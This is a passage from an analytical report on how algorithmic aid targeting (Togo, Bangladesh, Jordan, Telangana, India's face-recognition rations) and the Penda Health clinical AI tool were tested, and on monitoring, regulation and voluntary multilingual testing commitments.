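5. The model predicts the spending of every subscriber, and the programme pays those with the lowest predictions.

Models that estimate wealth from satellite images are also trained on places that surveys have covered. They predict an area's average wealth, so a poor family in a comfortable neighbourhood gets the neighbourhood's score.

People without phones do not appear in phone data. In a 2018–2019 survey in Togo, 71% of rural men owned a phone, compared with 33% of rural women. If several people share a SIM card, its records combine their activity. Recent migrants often buy a new SIM, which has no history to learn from.

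### The Togo study

In 2020 the government of Togo and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to send emergency cash to the poorest people in the country's 100 poorest cantons (the smallest administrative units). The programme, Novissi, had money for 29% of the people who registered there. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) built a model that used phone data to choose recipients and compared it with other methods. They used a phone survey of 8,915 people to assess the rural programme and a government survey of 4,171 households with phone records to simulate a national one. The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would miss.

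| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest phone spending first | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers first (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
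| Proxy means test | Not tested | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone model was the best option available for Togo's rural programme, but it missed more than half of the poorest people. In the national simulation, it did slightly worse than paying farm workers. A proxy means test would have done much better, but Togo had no household register to base one on.

The rural figures also rest on a weak measure of who is poor. The phone interviews could not measure spending in detail, so "poor" meant poor according to a proxy means test, which explained only 48% of the variation in spending nationally. A version built for rural areas explained 17% of the variation there.

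Most voters in the eligible cantons never completed registration, so the model could not select them. About 40% tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The model selected 61% of the poor people who registered. If poor people tried and succeeded as often as everyone else, the programme would have reached about 18% of poor voters (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61). The true figure was probably lower, because 27% of registrations came from SIM cards without a usable history. Eligibility also depended on where people had registered to vote, so someone who had since moved to a poor canton could not qualify.

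For their fairness audit, Aiken and colleagues compared groups by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, number of children and marital status. One measure was:

parity gap = share of the group that the method selects − share of the group that is poor

The study also tested whether the phone model ranked some groups as richer or poorer than they really were. The model was not systematically more likely to exclude women than men, and differences between ethnic groups were small. Choosing recipients by area produced the largest gaps.

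This is much more reassuring about the model than about the programme. A parity gap can be zero even if the method selects the wrong people within a group. The audit also left out many of the poorest, because it covered only heads of households with phone records. Households that gave no phone number spent an average of $1.75 per person per day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

### Other countries and old data

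Predictions of poverty from phone records become less accurate as people's circumstances and phone habits change. When Aiken and colleagues used a model about 18 months out of date, the share of payments going to poor people fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, which erased nearly all of the phone method's advantage over choosing recipients by area. A fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so they could not be scored from that year's records.

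The method also works better in some countries than in others. For *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026), Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues trained separate models in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual household assets was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The samples differed greatly, and the Afghan one had only 528 households, all in rural parts of one province. Accuracy also fell in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire when the team looked only at rural or only at urban people, which suggests that the models succeed partly by distinguishing urban from rural people. For food security, the correlation was at most 0.17 in any country, so a programme looking for hungry people should not rely on phone records.

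*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several methods identified the poorest 21% of households in southern Bangladesh. A proxy means test missed 48% of these households, phone records missed 68%, and meetings where neighbours chose who was poorest missed 74%. Random choice would have missed 79%. The neighbours were more likely to choose widows, so some of their "errors" may reflect a different idea of need. Phone records and neighbours were both somewhat less accurate for ethnic and religious minorities. Unlike in Togo, households without phones were no poorer than the rest, so testers need to check locally who is missing from phone data.

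Aiken and colleagues still calculate that phone records would be the best value for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, those with little money per household screened. They are judging by total benefit, and the eligible people the method misses would go without aid.

Satellite-based wealth maps can look more accurate than they are. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. It explained 75% of the variation in wealth, about as much as the best earlier models, but of the neighbourhoods below a poverty line, it wrongly placed 20% above it. To reduce such errors, they had the model predict a range for each neighbourhood and leave the neighbourhood unclassified if the range crossed the line. This held errors in each direction to 5% and left 31% of neighbourhoods for a survey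 team to visit. The 5% limit holds on average, not for every region or minority, and it depends on a recent survey of the places where the programme will work.

Using a model in a country absent from its training data can cause further errors. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026), predictions for such countries still tracked differences in wealth well, but were less reliable for absolute levels of wealth. An agency could therefore rank districts correctly but misjudge which ones fall below the poverty line.

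### Jordan: when the rule is the problem

Takaful, a cash programme in Jordan that the World Bank helps to finance, ranks families by income and well-being to decide who gets money. Human Rights Watch's *Poverty Targeting Algorithms Harm Rights* (2023) concludes that errors, discriminatory policies and stereotypes about poverty undermine the programme. It excludes some owners of modest businesses, according to the Associated Press's *World Bank, Jordan use flawed formula for aid to kingdom* (2023).

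Better data would not necessarily help people who are wrongly excluded. A formula that treats owning a shop as a sign of wealth will rank a shopkeeper who is deep in debt as comfortable, even if every entry in her record is correct. A benchmark that used the programme's own definition of poverty as the answer key would mark that ranking as correct.

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan and the World Bank to move towards universal payments instead. In the Togo study, however, Aiken and colleagues calculated that sharing Novissi's $4 million equally among registrants, at about $26 each, would do less good than any of the targeting methods, provided the programme chose a sensible number of recipients. They assumed a fixed budget, but worthwhile universal support would need a larger one. Targeting seems easier to defend for a small emergency fund than for a permanent programme that people depend on.

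### Telangana: the wrong man's car

In the Indian state of Telangana, software called Samagra Vedika links government databases to build a single profile of each person. Officials use it to decide who gets subsidised food. The software mistook Bismillah Bee's late husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, for a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, according to an investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center. Bee waited more than seven years for rations. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* recounts that when officials accepted the mistake, they gave another reason to refuse her.

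The state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. It first said that all these people were making fraudulent claims and that removing them had saved large sums. The Reporters' Collective found that more than 15,000 people had wrongly lost food. These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody has established whether each cancellation was justified. Some cancellations may also have had nothing to do with the software.

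India's Supreme Court said the state should have been more cautious and ordered officials to verify all the cancelled cards in the field, according to The News Minute's *SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the state nevertheless used the same software for new applications. More recently, a campaign group has objected that about 85% of families reportedly get free rice despite the income limits, according to Hyderabad Mail's *Forum flags Telangana free rice distribution*. Such wide coverage probably leaves out fewer poor families, but it doesn't show whether people like Bee are back on the list.

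### Face recognition for food in India

India's child nutrition programme gives take-home food to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. Since July 2025, workers at local centres have had to confirm each recipient's identity with a phone app. The recipient first verifies her national identity number, Aadhaar, with a one-time password sent to the phone linked to it. The app then compares her face with her Aadhaar photograph.

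Both steps can fail. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a 26-year-old mother who lost her rations ten weeks after giving birth. Her photograph was eight years old, and her linked phone was with her husband in Delhi. Rizwan interviewed more than 15 workers in three states, which is enough to show how such failures happen but not how common they are.

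Official figures also do not show how many people went without rations because of face recognition. By the end of December 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people had received rations through face recognition. Rizwan describes the rest as locked out, but some may have received nothing because their centre had no food, a problem Rizwan also reports from Jharkhand. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 97.87% had completed identity checks and face matching by June 2026, leaving 932,322 people unmatched. The rate was 99.94% in Karnataka and 74.99% in Arunachal Pradesh.

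Some of the improvement may come from deleting women who fail the face check. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to delete women who kept failing and enrol others who could pass. If 90 of 100 women match and a worker deletes eight of the other ten, the rate rises to 98% without anyone else getting food. The official number of eligible people fell from 47.3 million to 43.7 million between December and June. Children growing too old for the programme or a change in who counts as "active" could also explain some of that fall.

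The ministry told parliament that the app can match faces offline, that women can nominate someone to collect their food, and that a helpline operates in 17 languages. It did not say how many people had gone without food because of failed checks. The women Rizwan interviewed had not heard of the helpline. In February 2026 the ministry began to accept other identity documents from pregnant women and new mothers if a supervisor approves, but the women still have to pass a face check.

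A researcher found Google's ML Kit in the app. Google replied that developers are responsible for how they use ML Kit, and that it detects faces but cannot recognise individuals. If so, other software must do the matching, and the ministry has not said whether anyone tested that software on pregnant women. A useful test would compare photographs taken years apart, before and during pregnancy, on the cheap phones the workers use.

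### Auditing the people left out

A benchmark starts from a system's existing records, so it misses people who have none. An audit of exclusion needs a list made independently of the system. Testers can make one by picking villages at random, visiting every household, and asking who is entitled, who applied, and at what stage the others gave up. They should look especially for people without phones or identity papers and for newly arrived families.

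Testers should also visit a random sample of people whom the programme refused or deleted. If Telangana had checked 400 of its 1.86 million cancelled cards and found that 8% of the holders were entitled to food, the margin of error would have been about 2.7 percentage points. The state could then have estimated that it had wrongly cancelled between 100,000 and 200,000 cards. Visiting 400 homes before the cancellations took effect would have cost little compared with the harm of wrongly cancelling so many cards.

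Testers should track failures per person as well as per transaction. If 1,000 women each have six monthly face scans and 5% of the scans fail, 300 women might each miss one ration, or 50 women might miss all six. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but missing six rations is much worse for a pregnant woman with anaemia than missing one.

Appeals can correct individual mistakes only if people know about the decision and can challenge it. The programme should tell them in their own language which fact counted against them, let them appeal in person without a phone or password, and give a local official the power to correct the record. It should normally keep providing food until someone has checked the case. Auditors can test the appeals process by following a sample of cases and recording how long each takes and whether the food arrives.

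Appeals cannot replace the household survey. If a programme wrongly refuses 10,000 people, 500 appeal and 400 win, the 80% success rate shows that many contested decisions are wrong. It does not cover the 9,500 who never appealed, who are likely to include the people with the least time, money and schooling.

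## Trials and monitoring in live use, and what rules require

A tool with excellent test scores helps patients only if its advice arrives in time, someone acts on it and the clinic has the drug it recommends. A rural clinic with a slow connection and drug shortages may therefore gain much less than a city clinic from equally good advice.

Staff may also ignore an AI tool's advice. Mirugwe describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns American hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of cases and raised so many false alarms that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Ignoring a poor tool can be sensible, so a low response rate doesn't show whether the tool or its users are at fault.

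### One tool, two studies

Penda Health is a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's support tool, AI Consult, sends the notes to GPT-4o each time the officer finishes a section of the patient's record. A green light means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the officer can choose to read, and red means there is a warning the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer makes every decision, and the patient never sees the tool.

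*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes problems that testing before launch had missed. Responses slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote up a visit after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so warnings about the prescription came too late. Others asked Penda to include locally available drugs in the advice.

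Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics as part of its quality improvement work. The study reports 39,849 visits in its headline count, but the totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from a random sample of visits. Over the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging by the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

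The second study was a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of patients instead of individuals. Each group was the patients of one clinical officer, because an officer who used the tool for one patient would still remember its advice when seeing the next. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports the results. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

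| | Quality-improvement study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Main outcome | Errors visible in the notes of 5,666 visits | Treatment failure in 9,347 patients |
| Who judged it | 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya | Six family physicians in Kenya |
| Patients without follow-up data | About 60% | About 1% |
| Funder | OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o | Gates Foundation |

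The raw failure rate was slightly lower for the officers without the tool, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues found 23% lower odds of failure with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

Adjusting for clinic can reverse a result when the two groups are spread differently across clinics. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of patients with the tool and 5% without it at a busy clinic, and for 1% and 1.25% at a quiet one. If 60% of the tool group but only 20% of the other group attend the busy clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.8% with the tool and 2.0% without it, even though the tool lowers the rate at both clinics. Something similar probably happened at Penda, where one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the rest.

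### Why better notes did not become better health

The two studies' results are more similar than their headlines suggest. The first also found no significant difference in how patients felt. Among patients who answered a call eight days later, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The trial also found better notes with the tool, with about 70% higher odds of experts giving the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan a higher rating.

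Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, as University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* notes in explaining the result. The first study's doctors found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most errors cannot have led to treatment failure.

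This makes a modest benefit very hard to detect. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that drop would take about 138,000 patients, based on the sample-size formula for comparing groups and the trial's own allowance for similarities between patients of the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues give a similar figure, more than 100,000, for detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.

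Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases.

Some of the improvement in the notes may also reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a doctor who reads only the notes cannot tell whether a missing question was never asked or just not written down. In the trial, 76% of patients with fever in the tool group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 315 patients.

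The trial may understate what the tool can do. It began four days after the first study ended, in nearly the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Penda also checks its clinicians' work more closely than many clinics do, which leaves less to improve. However, Penda coached clinicians heavily during the first study. In the month before the coaching began, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4% lower, and both differences could be due to chance. A clinic that introduces a similar tool without coaching may see no greater benefit.

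Reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues call it safe, but they acknowledge that the trial could not rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital. With so few events, the odds of death or admission could have been almost twice as high with the tool.

### Did every group benefit?

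Neither study reported the tool's effect by patients' language, income or literacy. Korom and colleagues adjusted their results for age, sex and whether patients had insurance, but this doesn't show whether each group benefited equally. The trial compared children with adults, weekdays with weekends, day with night, and a few priority conditions with all others. It found no clear differences, but only 356 patients came at night. A 2% failure rate would mean about seven failures among them, far too few to compare.

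The trial also excluded people whom researchers could not reach by telephone for follow-up. Its results are therefore least informative about patients without a phone, who may be poorer and find it harder to return if treatment fails.

Language could matter even though patients never use the tool, because it receives only what the officer understood and typed. If an officer misunderstands a patient who speaks little Swahili or English, the tool will check an inaccurate account. Recording each patient's preferred language and whether anyone interpreted would have taken little effort. There would still have been too few treatment failures to compare small groups, but researchers could have compared the quality of the notes and how often officers followed the alerts.

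### What to log, and which cases to review

Developers can continue many of these comparisons after a trial ends. They should record each stage separately and compare results by language, clinic and type of device, and by sensitive characteristics where people have agreed to share them.

| Stage | What to record | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the tool | Sessions started, dropped and finished, and waiting times | Speakers of one language often give up halfway |
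| Advice | The answer, and the exact version of the model, instructions and app | Quality changes on the day of an update |
| Action | Whether the user followed the advice, and if not, why | Clinics in one district lack the recommended drug |
| Result | Whether the patient reached care and recovered | One group gets as many referrals but completes fewer |

Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last alert was still red. At first this was 35% to 40% for clinicians with and without the tool. After Penda fixed faults and began coaching, the share fell to 20% among those with the tool. The measure is useful but ambiguous, since a clinician may not have seen or read the alert, or may have had a good reason to reject it. It also becomes less reliable once managers rank clinicians by it, as Penda did, because clinicians can clear an alert by rewording their notes without changing the treatment.

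Reviewers need to read cases that raised no alarm as well as those that did. Doctors in the first study found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's last rating for treatment was green. A safety review that covers only red alerts would miss all of these errors.

Services should sample each language separately. Suppose a service answers 9,000 questions a month in Twi and 1,000 in Ewe. A random sample of 200 answers would include only about 20 in Ewe, so it is better to review 100 in each language. If 2% of the Twi answers and 8% of the Ewe answers are unsafe, the service can report both figures and weight them by use to get an overall rate of 2.6% (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8). Averaging the two rates without weighting them would give 5%.

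Reviewers should add every complaint and serious incident, but keep these out of the estimated rates, since they are not a random sample.

### People who stop using it

Satisfaction can rise because unhappy users have left. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and 30 of the other 40 stop using the system, satisfaction among those who remain rises from 60% to 86%. Ratings inside the app have the same weakness. Penda's clinicians rated only one in eight responses and approved of 94.5% of those.

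To catch this, developers can follow everyone who first used the tool in a given month and report, for each group, how many still use it three months later. They should then phone or visit a random sample of those who stopped to ask why. Some will have recovered or changed jobs, while others may have found that the tool didn't understand them.

Averages also hide clinicians who disengage from the tool. At Penda, most clinicians left fewer alerts unresolved over time, but the tenth with the highest rates of unresolved alerts got worse again towards the end. If such clinicians work mainly in one district, patients there lose most of the benefit even though the tool works as well as it does elsewhere.

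### When to suspend a tool

Before a tool goes live, a programme should decide what would make it suspend the tool, while there are no bad results to explain away. Pant and colleagues want developers to publish these triggers along with the rules for passing a case to a person. If there is even one credible report that the tool's advice caused a death or serious injury, the programme should pause it immediately while experts investigate.

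More common problems need a numerical limit. Suppose a programme reviews 100 answers a month in each language, tolerates 2% that are unsafe, and acts when it finds five or more. If the true rate is still 2%, it will find five or more by chance in about 5% of months. If the rate has risen to 8%, the programme has a 91% chance of noticing within a month. But with ten languages, there would be a false alarm in at least one of them in about 41% of months. After a first alarm, the programme should therefore review a larger sample and have a person check every answer in that language, then suspend the system in that language if the larger sample confirms the problem.

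Suspending the service also harms people who have no other source of help, so the programme needs a substitute, such as a telephone line staffed by a nurse. The programme should be able to suspend one language or one function without closing the whole service.

### When the model changes

Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Penda built AI Consult so that it could easily swap the model, but a model with a better average score does not guarantee better results for every group, as happened with the larger version of Whisper and Indian accents. Changes to the prompts also matter. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated while Penda was still revising its prompts, and to 4% to 7% afterwards.

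A sensible retest has three stages:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same stored questions, including some that nobody has published, and compare them within each group as matched pairs.
2. Run the new version on live cases without showing its output, which Penda calls shadow mode, and have local experts review the cases where the two versions disagree.
3. Release it at a few sites first, and keep the old version ready in case results get worse.

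Shadow mode raises an ethical problem because it hides warnings that might help patients. In the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to the tool. Running in the background, the tool had produced several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs. Nobody can know whether showing them would have saved the patient. Programmes that use shadow mode should have someone read the most urgent hidden alerts immediately, even if intervening weakens the comparison.

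### What regulators require

Mirugwe finds that regulators generally allow a device onto the market because it is accurate, without requiring a prospective test in the population that will use it. In the United States, 96.4% of AI medical devices went through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, without evidence from clinical trials. Of the 950 AI devices that the US regulator had authorised by November 2024, 60 were later recalled. Mirugwe reports that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, mostly because of diagnostic errors.

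Some countries ask for local evidence. China requires local trials for its highest-risk class of device, and India's 2025 draft guidance would require clinical validation of AI imaging software. The European Union's AI Act sets the most demanding conditions before sale, but does not yet specify trials that measure patients' outcomes. National rules can also miss differences within a country, since a trial in a Delhi hospital could satisfy a regulator but reveal little about how well the system works in a health centre in rural Jharkhand.

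Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. An ethics committee and two county governments approved the trial, but their approval covered only research, so a clinic that bought a similar tool for everyday use might not need anyone's permission.

Buyers often cannot fill the gap themselves, because fewer than 30% of authorised devices come with information about whom they were trained on. That figure, from Mirugwe, covers a decade in which practice has been changing, so newer devices may do better. Disclosure would help a clinic spot an obvious mismatch, such as a tool trained only on adults, but the clinic would still need separate test results for each group to know how well the tool works for them.

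These requirements face practical obstacles. Companies treat much of their data as proprietary, and some train models on records that never leave the hospitals, so those companies may not know exactly whom the records cover. Mirugwe sees these obstacles as reasons to phase in the requirements rather than abandon them.

### What researchers should report

Reporting standards are checklists of what a published study should include. The right one depends on the kind of study:

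- **TRIPOD+AI** covers models that predict a person's risk or diagnosis.
- **STARD-AI** covers studies of diagnostic accuracy.
- **CONSORT-AI** covers clinical trials of AI tools, and Agweyu and colleagues followed it.

None of these checklists sets a minimum level of performance, so a study can follow its checklist perfectly and still describe a bad tool. They are useful because they let readers check the claims. For example, readers could tell from the published counts of the eye-screening project in Punjab that its sensitivity and specificity had probably been swapped.

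Pant and colleagues propose a one-page card for buyers who won't read a full paper. It would give the exact version tested, the intended use, the worst result for any group or site, what happens when the tool fails, and whether the evidence comes from a laboratory, a pilot or several sites. The worst result is probably the most useful line for a clinic whose patients belong to that group.

### The New Delhi commitments

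General-purpose models such as GPT-4o usually reach clinics without medical authorisation, so much of their testing depends on what developers choose to do. In February 2026, leading companies signed two voluntary commitments at an international AI summit in New Delhi. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that they committed to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

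OpenAI had already launched IndQA, a test of Indian languages and culture, three months before the summit, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI develops IndQA to improve AI reasoning across India’s languages* (2025). Local experts wrote its questions and marking criteria. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* says the company kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed. This leaves room to measure progress, but a score does not show how often a model answers an ordinary question well. It may also put OpenAI's older models at a disadvantage against competitors' models.

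In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues from Microsoft, the Indian data organisation Karya and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tested models in 11 languages. They first interviewed civil society organisations about what people would ask a chatbot, then had data workers who knew the local languages and culture write the questions. According to Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the work included more than 25,000 questions in six fields and over 100,000 human ratings.

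Anthropic is working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests covering agriculture and law in Indian languages, and intends to make them public. Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input* reports 90,000 human ratings of 30 models in ten languages. This work should help Indian programmes, but it is of no direct use to a clinic that works in Dagbani.

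The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited the commitments in its July 2026 guidance on testing for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages. It recommends reporting results by language instead of as one score, and checking LLM judges separately in each language. In joint tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, LLM judges and human experts disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu. Health programmes could adopt both recommendations unchanged.

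### Is voluntary testing enough?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that they are quicker to agree than laws and may be all that is available. At the summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI, so the United States, where many of the largest developers are based, would probably not have joined a binding agreement. Developers can also test a model before anyone else has access to it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that having any commitments was a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

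Critics reply that a company can keep such a promise by testing a few convenient languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitments as a major step but warn that they could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent researchers to have access to models without legal threats, and object that current access schemes let companies choose their own evaluators. They also want companies to publish detailed results and tell the communities that helped with a test what has improved since. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objects instead that the summit's official outcome left out dangers such as harm to children.

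Companies have a good reason to keep some test questions private, since a model may later train on published ones. But they can still publish the scores for each language, the number of questions and who marked the answers.

Voluntary testing seems useful for deciding which models are worth trying, but too weak a basis for using one on patients, because the developer chooses which languages to test and has no duty to act on a bad result. Companies keep making new pledges, and LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several of the same companies agreed to ten principles for responsible development in December 2026.

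Health ministries and donors can write requirements into their contracts without waiting for a law. They could require an independent local test with results for each main language, access to the logs, notice before any change of model, and the right to suspend the tool without penalty. A small clinic has little power to insist on such terms, but a ministry or donor that pays for hundreds of clinics has much more.
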